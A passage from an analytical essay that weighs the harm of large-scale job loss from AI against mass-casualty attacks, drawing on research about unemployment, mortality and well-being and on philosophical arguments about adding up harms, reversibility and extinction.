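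However, Sullivan and von Wachter say that their results may overstate the average effect, because the men had held stable jobs for years, nearly 30% of the displaced men came from the steel industry, and Pennsylvania was in a severe slump. In Europe, one study found that Swedish men died at a higher rate for up to four years after their workplace closed, while another found no such effect in Finland.

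The review by Roelfs and colleagues covers many more people but controls less well for selection. It pooled 235 estimates from 42 studies in 15 countries, with more than 20 million people. After adjustment for age and other factors, people who had been unemployed died at 1.63 times the rate of the comparison group. The ratio was 1.78 for men, 1.37 for women, and 1.25 for people between 50 and 65.

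Most of these studies compared people out of work with people who had jobs, so the unemployed group included people who had lost work because of poor health. In studies that adjusted for habits such as smoking and drinking, the ratio was 24% lower. This adjustment removes part of the real harm if people drink more because they have lost their jobs, but it corrects an error if heavy drinkers are more likely to lose their jobs. Roelfs and colleagues leave the question of cause open. Both probably happen, in which case 63% overstates the long-term effect of unemployment itself.

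The timing of a job loss also seems to matter. Noelke and Beckfield (2014), in *Recessions, job loss, and mortality among older US adults*, studied Americans who were employed at some point between the ages of 45 and 66. Those who lost a job during a recession died at 1.6 times the rate of those who did not lose one (margin of error 1.1 to 2.3). Job loss outside a recession made no detectable difference to the death rate.

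Selection would tend to produce the opposite pattern, since employers who dismiss only a few people can choose the least healthy. A likelier explanation is that people who lose a job in good times soon find another. People could not do that if jobs were lost across the whole economy, so the recession result is more relevant to AI.

### Why fewer people die in recessions

Death rates usually fall in recessions, although one would expect them to rise if unemployment raises the risk of death. American unemployment went from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933, which by Brenner's figure would imply over 40% more deaths. But José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux reported in *Life and Death During the Great Depression* (2009) that mortality fell at almost every age in those years. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 to 63.3 years.

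Some of that gain was part of a long improvement in public health. But Tapia Granados and Diez Roux found the same pattern throughout the 1920s and 1930s, with mortality peaking in boom years and falling in slumps. The exception was suicide, which rose during the Depression but accounted for less than 2% of deaths.

The Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 provides a better test, because it hit some parts of the United States much harder than others. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods* (2024), Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues compared local death rates with local rises in unemployment. A rise equal to the national one, about 4.6 percentage points, lowered the yearly death rate by 2.3%, and the effect lasted at least ten years. Each percentage point rise in unemployment therefore reduced deaths by 0.5%, whereas Brenner had estimated a 1.9% increase.

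Death rates fell by a similar percentage at all ages, so about three quarters of the avoided deaths were among the elderly, few of whom had jobs to lose. Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit came from the wider economic slowdown, and that cleaner air was an important part of it. Factories and trucks produce less soot when the economy slows, which helps retired people with weak lungs.

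These results are compatible with the Pennsylvania study. Suppose that 10,000 people in a population of a million adults would normally die in a year, and that 600,000 of the million are in the labor force. A recession puts 30,000 people out of work. About 120 of them would have died anyway, and if unemployment raises their risk by 63%, another 76 die. Everyone else's risk falls by 3%, which prevents about 296 deaths. Total deaths fall by 220, or 2.2%, even though deaths rise among the people who lost their jobs.

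Sullivan and von Wachter offer a similar explanation. For an average worker, a recession means a small loss of lifetime income and perhaps some extra free time. The displaced men they studied mostly found new work, but at much lower pay, so they lost income permanently without gaining much leisure. Their deaths were also spread over many years, while studies of recessions usually count deaths in the same year.

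Total deaths can therefore fall even when a minority suffers serious harm. Such a fall also shows that Brenner's figure does not hold in general, which rules out the forum essay's estimate of 100 million deaths.

### Russia in the 1990s

Economic collapse coincided with mass death in Russia. Men's life expectancy fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, an unusually large drop for an industrial country at peace. In a 2003 article in the *British Medical Journal*, Tamara Men and colleagues estimated that 2.5 to 3 million more Russians died in middle age between 1992 and 2001 than would have died at the 1991 rates. Several other former Soviet countries, including Ukraine and the Baltic states, had similar crises.

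Unemployment in Russia was about 8% in 1994, when deaths peaked, and rose to about 13% by 1998, while life expectancy partly recovered. The unemployment rate therefore does not explain the timing of the deaths. Many firms kept their workers on the books but paid them months late or not at all, and inflation had wiped out people's savings, so millions had lost their livelihoods without appearing in the unemployment figures.

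Researchers still dispute what killed them. Some emphasize alcohol. In 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev restricted its sale, and deaths fell sharply. The campaign ended a few years later, and vodka became cheap in the early 1990s. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller, 2013) found that deaths later rose most in the regions where the campaign had been most effective. On this account, many of the men who died in 1994 would have died earlier without the campaign.

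The other group blames the speed of economic reform. In *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) compared former communist countries and linked rapid mass privatization to a rise of about 13% in deaths among working-age men. They thought privatization did harm partly by causing unemployment. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and did not find a reliable effect. The Czech Republic doesn't fit the theory well, because it also privatized quickly but men there began to live longer.

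The two explanations are compatible, because a man who has not been paid for six months may well drink more when vodka is cheap. Alcohol seems to explain the timing better, and the loss of security may explain why so many men drank so dangerously. Russia's experience suggests that an economic shock is most deadly when wages, savings and public services fail together and something lethal is easy to buy.

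### Life satisfaction and mental health

People who lose their jobs are often unhappy for a long time, though most do not die early. In surveys that ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, unemployed people typically score half a point to a full point lower than they did when they had work. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Richard Lucas and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years. Those who lost their jobs became less satisfied and then recovered somewhat, but on average they did not return to their old level even after they found work again.

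The average effect on mental health looks smaller. *Mental health effects of unemployment and re-employment*, a review of 38 studies that followed people over time, found that symptoms such as depression and anxiety were 0.19 standard deviations worse among the unemployed. This means the average unemployed person has worse symptoms than about 58% of people with regular jobs. Symptoms improved by a similar or slightly larger amount when people went back to work. The reviewers rated this evidence as low-certainty. The average effect could also be small even if a minority become severely depressed.

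Unemployment seems less harmful when judged by how people feel from hour to hour than when judged by how satisfied they are with their lives. In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day* (2010), Andreas Knabe and colleagues asked Germans how they had felt during each activity of the previous day. Unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people, and they felt sadder while doing the same things. But they also spent more of the day on pleasant activities, since most people do not much enjoy working. Over the whole day, the two groups felt about equally good.

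### Lost income, lost purpose and stigma

Government payments can replace lost wages, but not the sense of purpose a job can give. How much of the harm from AI-driven job loss such payments could prevent therefore depends on how much of it comes from lost income.

The classic study of this question is from Marienthal, an Austrian village that lost its textile mill around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their research team found that nobody had a job in about three quarters of the village's 478 families. People had more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many books from the workers' library as before, although borrowing was free. Men stood about in the street and could hardly say how they had spent the day.

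Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for the day, contact with others outside the family, a status and a part in a shared purpose. But the Marienthal study also shows how much money matters. The researchers sorted families by attitude, from unbroken through resigned and despairing to apathetic. The unbroken families averaged 34 schillings a month for each adult or the equivalent in children, and the apathetic families averaged 19. All of them had lost the same mill, so the difference in income may explain much of the difference in attitude, although families that coped better may also have found more ways to earn a little.

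*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam et al., 2022) separated the effect of having work from the effect of having money. It randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or only a small payment for taking part. Paid work improved their mental well-being considerably more than the money did, and two thirds of those who had worked said they would work another week without pay. These results are hard to explain if people work only for the income. However, people in a refugee camp have very little else to do, so the effect may be weaker for laid-off workers who have hobbies and friends.

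For physical health, lost income seems to matter more. In the Pennsylvania study, long-term earnings fell by 15% to 20% after a layoff. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that this fall could account for 50% to 75% of the long-run rise in mortality, and that less stable earnings could account for perhaps another fifth. The men whose pay fell most tended to have the largest increases in risk of death. Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim this proves causation, since a man who becomes depressed after a layoff may both earn less and die sooner.

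Stigma is harder to measure, but retirement offers a way. When a long-term unemployed person in Germany reaches retirement, his income often changes little and he still has no job, but other people now call him retired. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that such people became markedly more satisfied with their lives, whereas the satisfaction of people who retired from a job changed little on average. A good part of the unemployed people's misery seems to have come from failing to do what others expected. But retirement also brings a secure pension and an end to compulsory job applications, so relief may explain part of the improvement.

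If stigma matters, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. Andrew Clark, in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), found this in Britain, where unemployed people reported higher well-being if they lived in regions with high unemployment or had an unemployed partner. Daniel Oesch and Oliver Lipps (2013) looked for the same effect in Germany and Switzerland and did not find it.

Studies of mortality also disagree. Roelfs and colleagues cite several that found unemployment more harmful when fewer people were out of work, whereas Noelke and Beckfield found job loss more harmful during recessions. The gap between employed and unemployed people may also narrow because those who still have jobs in a depressed region worry about losing them. It would therefore be unwise to assume that unemployment will stop harming people once it is widespread.

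### Job loss in a growing economy

All of these cases differ from AI-driven job loss because, with AI, output could rise while workers' incomes fall. When past economies lost jobs on a large scale, they usually produced less as well. American output fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, and Marienthal's mill stopped making cloth.

Suppose output is $100 and workers receive $60 of it. In a slump, output falls to $75 and workers get $45. To restore their income, a government would have to take half of the $30 that goes to everyone else. In an AI boom, output might rise to $150 while workers get only $15. They would lose three times as much as in the slump, but the government could restore their income with a third of the $135 that goes to everyone else. The harm would depend mostly on whether the government did this.

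Some evidence suggests that support of this kind saves lives. *Inequalities in US Life Expectancy by Area Unemployment Level, 1990–2010* cites a comparison in which unemployed people had 2.4 times the usual risk of death in the United States and 1.4 times in Germany, where benefits are more generous. Americans who received no unemployment benefits were among those in the poorest health. But Roelfs and colleagues found no significant difference between the United States and other countries after allowing for how the studies were done, so it is uncertain how much such support reduces deaths.

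Job loss in a growing economy might also come without the fall in deaths seen in past recessions, which saved lives largely because the economy slowed and the air became cleaner. If AI kept factories, trucks and power stations busy while people lost their jobs, the laid-off workers would still face a higher risk of death, but other people's risk might not fall to offset it. National death rates could then rise with unemployment, though far more slowly than Brenner estimated.

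Factory automation has already caused unemployment on a smaller scale. *Death by Robots?* (Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani, 2022) compared parts of the United States that adopted industrial robots at different rates between 1993 and 2007, when national output was mostly growing. Among people aged 45 to 54, each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men and about 4 more per 100,000 women. Drug overdoses were an important cause. The effects appeared weaker in states with more generous safety nets.

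A far worse precedent is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between 2 and 3 million people during a wartime boom. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen calculated that Bengal had only about 5% less food than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Farm laborers starved because the price of rice had risen far beyond their wages. Some historians think the shortage was larger than Sen believed. Few rich countries today would let people starve this way, but the famine shows that plentiful output does not protect people who can no longer earn enough to buy what they need.

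German retirees are a much more hopeful precedent. They have a secure income, and nobody thinks less of them for not working. Those who had been unemployed are happier once they retire. But people who lost their work to AI at 35 would need an income for decades and would have to find for themselves much of what Jahoda thought a job provides.

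## Many people harmed or fewer people killed

Both job loss and attacks can affect a few people or many, and the harm to each person can be mild or severe. If AI replaced every courtroom stenographer in Ohio, the harm might reach a few hundred households. A virus released on purpose could infect most of the world's population. Most people who caught it might recover within a week, while a worker who never earned a living again could lose his home and his health.

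A comparison therefore needs breadth and depth together, along with how long the harm lasts and how likely it is. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

expected harm = probability × people affected × loss per person per year × years

Deaths and lost work need a common unit to go into the same formula. One *life-year equivalent* is the loss of one year of healthy life, and a year lived in a worse state counts as a fraction of that. If a year out of work is a tenth worse than a year in work, ten such years count as much as losing one year of healthy life.

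### Twenty million deaths or a billion people out of work

Suppose a pandemic kills 20 million people who would each have had 30 more healthy years. The loss is 600 million healthy years. Suppose instead that AI puts a billion people, more than a quarter of the world's workers, out of work for ten years, and that each year out of work is as bad as losing 0.1 of a healthy year. Those 10 billion person-years of unemployment are as bad as losing a billion healthy years, so the job loss does more harm than the pandemic. The two would do equal harm if each year out of work were as bad as losing 0.06 of a healthy year.

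The figure of 0.1 has some support. *How (Not) to Make Trade-Offs Between Health and Other Goods* (Kauppinen, 2021) reports an estimate by the economist Richard Layard and colleagues that the psychological effect of a year of unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. People in rich countries average about 7.5 points, so the loss is about 9% of a year. Other surveys find a loss of half a point to a full point, or 7% to 13%. All of these are above the break-even loss of 6%, though not by much, and studies of how people feel from hour to hour suggest a loss close to zero. The percentages assume that a life rated 0 is no better than being dead. If a life rated 2 were no better than being dead, the 0.7 points would be 13% of a year.

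Economists made a similar comparison during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Death and Destitution*, Ferreira, Sterck and colleagues (2021) estimated that people had lost almost 20 million years of life to the disease by December 2020, and had spent over 120 million additional years in poverty because of the pandemic. By those figures, the poverty did more harm than the deaths if a year in poverty is worse than losing two months of life.

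Their estimates also suggest that 600 million life-years is too low for the imagined pandemic, because it leaves out the survivors' losses. If this pandemic also caused six years of poverty for every life-year lost, and each year of poverty counted as a loss of 0.1 life-years, the survivors would lose the equivalent of another 360 million. The total would be 960 million, almost the same as for the job loss. A pandemic is an economic disaster as well as a medical one, though the ratio of poverty to life-years lost might be very different for a deadlier disease.

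### Which input decides the result

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves out the survivors' losses. It compares how bad each harm would be if it happened, without accounting for how likely it is.

| Assumption | Pandemic (millions of life-years) | Job loss (millions of life-year equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| The original example | 600 | 1,000 |
| People are out of work for 3 years | 600 | 300 |
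| People are out of work for 30 years | 600 | 3,000 |
| Support halves the yearly loss to 0.05 | 600 | 500 |
| The pandemic kills 2 million people | 60 | 1,000 |
| The pandemic kills 200 million people | 6,000 | 1,000 |

Replacing lost pay might not be enough to halve the yearly loss. Layard and colleagues found that 1% more income raises life satisfaction by about 0.002 points. If each further 1% has the same effect, halving a person's income lowers life satisfaction by about 0.14 points, a fifth of the psychological effect of being out of work. Replacing all the lost pay would then reduce the yearly loss from about 0.11 to 0.09, still above the break-even point. To go below it, a society would also have to replace some of the status and purpose that people get from work. This calculation fits poor countries less well, because losing an income there can mean going hungry.

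Probability can change the result much more. If each event had a 2% chance of happening in the next decade, the expected harm would be 12 million life-years from the pandemic and 20 million from the job loss. If the pandemic had a 5% chance and the job loss 1%, the figures would be 30 million and 10 million. With the original numbers, the expected harms are equal when the pandemic is about 1.7 times as likely as the job loss.

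The comparison depends mostly on how likely each event is and how many people an epidemic would kill, so more precise research on the misery of unemployment would not settle it. Plausible values for the yearly loss from unemployment differ by a factor of two or three, and plausible durations by a factor of perhaps ten. But well-informed forecasters have differed by a factor of 200 over the chance of a human-caused epidemic, which could kill anywhere from 100,000 to many millions of people. Nobody has a reliable probability for a billion people losing their work either.

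### Deaths from unemployment

The loss of 0.1 a year applies only to people who are still alive, so early deaths caused by job loss have to be counted separately. In Sullivan and von Wachter's Pennsylvania study, the annual death rate was 1.3 per 1,000 higher among displaced men than among other men. If the same difference applied to a billion people, another 1.3 million would die each year, or 13 million over ten years.

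At 30 years each, those deaths would take away 390 million life-years, raising the total for job loss to 1.39 billion. The job loss would then do as much harm as the pandemic if the survivors lost only about 0.02 a year, instead of 0.06.

The estimate of thirteen million deaths is probably too high because it rests on an unadjusted difference among men who lost their jobs in unusually bad conditions. Income support might also prevent millions of these deaths, even if it did little for people's life satisfaction, because lost earnings seem to explain much of the added risk.

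### Jones in the transmitter room

All these sums assume that enough smaller losses can outweigh a death. As an example of where this can lead, Kauppinen cites the economist Paul Frijters, who calculated that unemployment from Covid lockdowns would do as much harm as the deaths of 1.7 million people with five good years left each. After adding other costs to well-being, Frijters concluded that governments should never have introduced any restrictions, even if 200 million people with three years left each had died as a result.

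The best-known argument against such sums is from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*. Scanlon imagines that electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in a television station's transmitter room, giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes, interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match that has an hour left. Jones's injury will not get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

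Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people would agree. One of his readers objected that Jones would be saved from a harm, while the viewers would only miss a benefit. If that distinction matters, the example has little bearing on unemployment, which harms the people who suffer it.

Scanlon's own explanation is that a moral principle must be justifiable to each person it affects. Jones can object to being left in agony, while each viewer can object only to missing 15 minutes of football, because no single person suffers the whole audience's disappointment. If one always compares people in pairs like this, a nerve-gas attack that kills 60 people is worse than a billion people losing their livelihoods, because nobody who loses a job loses as much as someone who dies.

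Comparing people in pairs also gives odd results when everyone faces the same harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which the tide is about to drown five swimmers on one rock and one on another, and a lifeguard has time to reach only one rock. All six have the same complaint about being left to drown, so tossing a coin seems fair under this method, but most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

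In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now accepts that he was wrong to refuse to let numbers count. He argues that if a lifeguard can save either one swimmer or five, the lone swimmer's reason to want to be saved balances that of one of the five. Nothing balances the reasons of the other four, so the lifeguard must save the five. This argument works because the harms are equal. If they were unequal, we would need to know how many smaller harms balance one larger harm, and Scanlon knows of no satisfactory general answer.

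He would still free Jones. In his view, reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and relevance depends on how the people are related as well as on how much they stand to lose. Even if the viewers paid the station for an uninterrupted match, he thinks Jones's pain releases the station from that obligation, so there are no broken promises to add up.

### Headaches and speed limits

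Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, defends adding up harms even when they are as small as headaches. He starts from the claim that one death is less bad than some very large number of mutilations. Those mutilations are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and the steps continue through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every step is right, and "less bad than" carries over from one step to the next as "taller than" does, then one death is less bad than some finite number of headaches.

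One way to resist this is to reject a step and hold that death is worse than any number of lesser harms. But then one death would be worse than the severe mutilation of every other sentient being in the universe, which Norcross finds hard to believe. Another way is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Norcross imagines a driver who can send a runaway trolley toward one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If each outcome is better than one of the others but worse than another, the driver has no permissible choice.

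Ten years without work might come somewhere in the middle of such a chain. Someone who accepts only the steps from death down to that point can conclude that enough lost livelihoods outweigh a death, while still denying that any number of headaches could.

Norcross also points out that societies already trade lives for small benefits. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would probably save many American lives each year, yet most people do not think the country is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience. Norcross does not think it matters that nobody knows which victims a lower limit would have saved. He argues that a governor who bombs a city to kill unidentified survivors of a disaster does wrong just as surely as one who learns their names first.

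He makes a similar argument about risk in *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998). One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since five of them would die on average. But people would reasonably run that risk to avoid a day-long headache. It seems to follow that one death is also better than five million such headaches.

The same approach applies to the two catastrophes. Suppose the same billion people faced either the pandemic, which would kill 20 million of them at random, or ten years without work. Each would have a 2% chance of dying in the pandemic. Some people would surely prefer that risk to a lost decade, and others would not, so the harms do not seem hugely different in size. But after the pandemic, 20 million people would be dead, and their loss would be no smaller because the gamble had seemed reasonable.

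### Which losses can outweigh a death

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, defends a middle position, on which only some harms can add up to outweigh a death. A person's claim to be helped is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. One then adds up the claims that count and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total.

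He tests whether a claim is strong enough by asking whether a person may avoid her own loss instead of saving a stranger's life. She may let the stranger die to avoid becoming paraplegic but not to avoid a headache, so enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Frances Kamm also holds this type of view, but argues that even paraplegia does not count against death in every context.

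In an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and members of a European philosophy mailing list, 64% gave answers that fit this view. Another 31% thought that no number of cases of either harm could outweigh a death, and 4% thought that enough cases of either could. The sample was not representative, but Voorhoeve also points to Oregon, where the public was outraged when officials in 1990 ranked capping teeth above treating terminal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective.

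Patrick Wu, in *Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics*, argues that this middle position is unstable. He imagines an unfathomably large number of people who each wait a few minutes for a show to start. If this is a moral catastrophe, then our intuitions about small harms are badly wrong, and we have no reason to trust them about headaches. If it barely matters, perhaps harms to separate people never add up, just as two slow runners don't have a combined sprinting ability to compare with Usain Bolt's.

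Wu prefers the view that such harms never add up, though he admits that a thousand deaths can seem disastrous in a way that one does not. The same is true of lost livelihoods. When every family in a town loses its income, the town is ruined, partly because neighbors who could have helped one family can no longer help each other.

Joe Horton argues that partial adding also gives unacceptable results in cases with risk and repeated decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflicts arise without risk, and attributes them to certain principles about how choices over time should fit together. The dispute matters here because governments would have to make repeated decisions about both AI harms without knowing who would suffer.

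Voorhoeve writes about health, so applying his test to jobs takes some further judgment. Suppose a woman has just enough savings either to retrain and avoid lifelong unemployment, or to pay for an operation that would save a stranger's life. Most people would probably say that she may retrain. Her choice would be much harder to defend if retraining only spared her three months at home on nearly full pay. Kauppinen gives a lost Christmas bonus as an example of a loss that carries no weight against a life. Lasting loss of a livelihood therefore seems to count, while a short spell of unemployment on nearly full pay probably does not.

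Where the line falls depends on how much people must sacrifice for strangers. Scanlon's contractualism requires a slight or even moderate sacrifice to prevent something very bad from happening to someone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Ashford argues that the same reasoning requires much more, such as giving most of one's income to aid agencies. If she is right, it is wrong to put most of one's income ahead of a stranger's life, so under Voorhoeve's test lost income alone would be too weak a claim to count against a death.

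This could reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose that 900 million of the billion unemployed people get by on benefits and each lose 0.05 life-year equivalents a year, while 100 million are ruined and each lose 0.55. The average is still 0.1. But if only the ruined people's losses can be weighed against deaths, the total over ten years is 550 million life-year equivalents, slightly less than the pandemic's 600 million. Deaths caused by unemployment would also count, and adding them could easily make job loss the greater harm again.

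Adding everything up can also make mass unemployment look harmless. Suppose the AI boom that put a billion people out of work also tripled the incomes of 4 billion others. By Layard and colleagues' figures, each of the 4 billion would gain about 0.03 life-year equivalents a year. Their total gain would be about 117 million a year, more than the 100 million that the unemployed lose. Someone who adds up all gains and losses would have to call this an improvement, even if nobody shared the new wealth with the unemployed. People who think that a richer person's extra comforts cannot make up for someone else's ruin have a reason to reject unlimited adding, but they may be the same people who rank job loss as a catastrophe because it harms so many.

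### Deliberate killing

Many people would say that a terrorist attack is worse than an accident that kills the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares torture with a lightning strike that causes similar injuries. A contractualist holds that the torture is morally much worse because another person causes the suffering, which is an affront to the victim's dignity. A utilitarian can agree that the torture is worse, but attributes the difference to the torturer's gross lack of benevolence and considers the injuries equally bad.

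Scanlon thinks that intentions mainly affect blame, and usually do not determine whether an act is permissible. On this view, a man who releases a virus to kill people deserves far more blame than an insurer that replaces its clerks. It doesn't follow that a government should do more to prevent an intended death than an unintended one. Some philosophers hold that killing is wrong even when its results would be at least as good as those of not killing. This limits what people may do, but doesn't settle whether a government should use police to prevent one murder or safety inspectors to prevent two accidents.

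If deliberate deaths deserved extra weight, each would have to count about 1.7 times as much as other deaths for the pandemic in the example to equal the job loss. That weight is not absurd, but it is awkward that it would disappear if the same virus escaped from a laboratory by accident and killed the same 20 million people. Job loss can also involve wrongdoing. A legislature that could easily restore workers' incomes but refuses may wrong them, even though nobody set out to put them out of work.

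Intent also matters in practice, because an attacker who fails can try again and look for a way around whatever stopped him. This may well make attacks more worrying, and it should be counted in the estimate of their probability, but it doesn't make each death a greater loss.

### Harm to people who are already poor

Losing $10,000 a year does far more damage to a family with $12,000 than to one with $200,000. An economist who adds up lost dollars will miss this. Hammitt, Turquier and Voorhoeve describe an alternative called social welfare analysis, which estimates how a policy affects each person's well-being and then combines the results. It can also give more weight to people who are badly off.

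Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, even when the gain in well-being is the same size. Derek Parfit gave an example in which a doctor can either spare one woman, Blue, 100 days of pain or spare each of many other people 10 days. Most people would help Blue. But if everyone faces 100 days of pain, and the doctor can either spare Blue all of hers or spare everyone 10 days, Parfit thinks it is clearly wrong to help only Blue. He argues that the reason to favor Blue in the first case is that she would otherwise be so much worse off than the others.

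Giving priority to the poor would have increased the weight of lost livelihoods in the Covid pandemic. Ferreira and colleagues found that the burden of deaths was heavier in richer countries and the burden of poverty was heavier in poorer ones. An engineered virus might distribute these burdens differently, especially if it killed young adults and spread fastest where hospitals were scarce.

AI might first replace well-paid office workers in rich countries, many of whom have savings and can claim benefits, so their losses would get little extra weight. If it then replaced call-center workers whose wages support large families in poor countries, their losses would get much more. Suppose 300 million of the billion people in the example are poor and their losses count double. The total for job loss rises from 1 billion to 1.3 billion. If half of the pandemic's victims are equally poor, the same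 rule raises its total from 600 million to 900 million.

The answer also depends on whether "worse off" refers to people's present circumstances or their whole lives. A well-paid woman who dies at 30 has far less life than a man who loses his job at 55 and lives to 80. She may therefore be worse off over her whole life, and giving priority to the worse off would then favor preventing her death.

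## Whether each harm can be undone

*Reversibility* means whether people can undo a harm or society can recover from it, how quickly, and with what resources. Attacks seem worse than job loss by this measure, because death is permanent while someone who loses a job at 55 may have another at 56. Reversibility is also part of OpenAI's rules, under which a danger can meet the last of five criteria by being "irremediable".

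However, a harm can be reversible in one sense and not in another. After a flood, nobody can bring back the drowned, but the survivors may rebuild the town within a few years, though only if someone with money and machinery is able and willing to help. A comparison should therefore ask separately whether the victims can get back what they lost, whether their society can recover, and whether the people who could repair the damage will still have the power to do it. Attacks are least reversible for their victims, while the strongest argument that job loss is irreversible is that the people who could repair the damage may lose the power to do so.

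### Recovery from an attack

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, but societies recovered quickly. American life expectancy fell by about 12 years in 1918, and by 1919 it was higher than before the pandemic. The economists Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated in 2020 that the disease cut output per person by about 6% in a typical country, a drop similar to that in a bad recession. But some survivors suffered lasting harm. Douglas Almond found in 2006 that Americans whose mothers caught the flu while pregnant with them were up to 15% less likely to finish high school.

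Recovery from the Black Death was much slower. The plague killed between a third and a half of Europeans from 1347 to 1351, and England did not regain its earlier population until the seventeenth century. But with so few workers left, landlords had to compete for them. By the middle of the fifteenth century, an English laborer's wages bought about twice as much as before the plague, despite Parliament's attempt to freeze wages in 1351. AI could have the opposite effect by leaving people alive and making their labor less valuable.

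These precedents apply somewhat less well to a modern society, which depends on specialists and long supply chains. A medieval village could grow its own food after losing half its people, but a modern city might not be able to keep its water and electricity running after the same loss. Unlike a natural epidemic, an attack could also include a second disease, released while the first was still spreading. But the survivors would have vaccines, antibiotics and written instructions for nearly everything they needed to rebuild.

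Most damage from cyberattacks can be repaired. The shipping company Maersk lost almost its whole network to NotPetya in 2017, and its staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They were lucky that a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one machine before the attack, because it held the only intact copy of the data that controlled access to the network. The theft of information is harder to undo. In a breach disclosed in 2015, hackers took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from the US government's personnel office, and those people can't change their fingerprints. An attack that physically destroyed large power transformers could also take years to repair, because factories make few of them and have long waiting lists.

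Governments usually keep the power to respond after an attack, and they often gain more power, which can itself cause lasting damage. Within a week of the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible, and presidents were still relying on that authorization more than twenty years later. Some means of attack would also remain. Descendants of the 1918 virus still circulate, and nobody can take back a weapon's instructions once thousands of people have downloaded them.

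### Why extinction is different

Human extinction cannot be undone. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilization might then last for a very long time. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater.

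A rough calculation shows how much this could change the comparison. About 130 million babies are born each year. If that continued for another million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, 130 trillion more people would be born. A 1 in 6.5 million chance of extinction would then mean the loss of 20 million lives on average, as many as would certainly be lost in the imagined pandemic. Bostrom reasons this way in his 2013 paper and concludes that reducing existential risk should come before almost any other way of helping humanity.

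The main objection is that people who never exist lose nothing. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued that morality requires us to make people happy, but not to create happy people. On this view extinction is terrible because eight billion people die, and the loss of future generations adds little or nothing to that. Parfit replied that a policy that left the world barely livable in 300 years would change which couples met and when they had children, so the people who suffered from it would not otherwise have been born. If only harm to particular people counts, the policy harms none of them, which few can accept. We can give future people some weight without giving each possible life as much weight as a present one, but philosophers don't agree on how.

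Anyone who accepts Parfit's argument still has to ask which harm is more likely to end humanity's future. A virus would have to reach isolated islands and research stations and kill almost everyone it infected. The mirror-image organisms that Amodei describes might come closer to doing that. But an existential catastrophe can also leave everyone alive. If economy-wide job loss could permanently ruin humanity's prospects, it would deserve the same special weight as extinction.

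### Repairing lost livelihoods

Someone who loses a job can get another, but seldom gets back everything that went with the old one. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who had worked for the same employer for at least three years before a mass layoff. They estimated that men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years' worth of their former earnings over the rest of their working lives, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth.

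Long unemployment makes it harder to find work. Kory Kroft, Fabian Lange and Matthew Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 invented job applications to American employers and varied how long each applicant had been out of work. Employers called back fewer applicants with longer gaps, and most of the decline came within the first eight months. Job loss can also harm workers' children. Philip Oreopoulos, Marianne Page and Ann Huff Stevens (2008) followed Canadian children whose fathers had lost jobs when firms closed, and found that as adults they earned about 9% less than similar children whose fathers had kept their jobs.

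All of these people were looking for work when employers still needed workers. If AI did most jobs, a gap on a résumé would matter less, and undoing the harm would mean replacing wages with some other income. Suppose the United States paid every adult $25,000 a year. With about 265 million adults, this would cost $6.6 trillion a year, or about a fifth of national output. Amodei considers a future in which output grows by 10% to 20% a year. After ten years of growth at 10%, the same payment would take about 8% of output.

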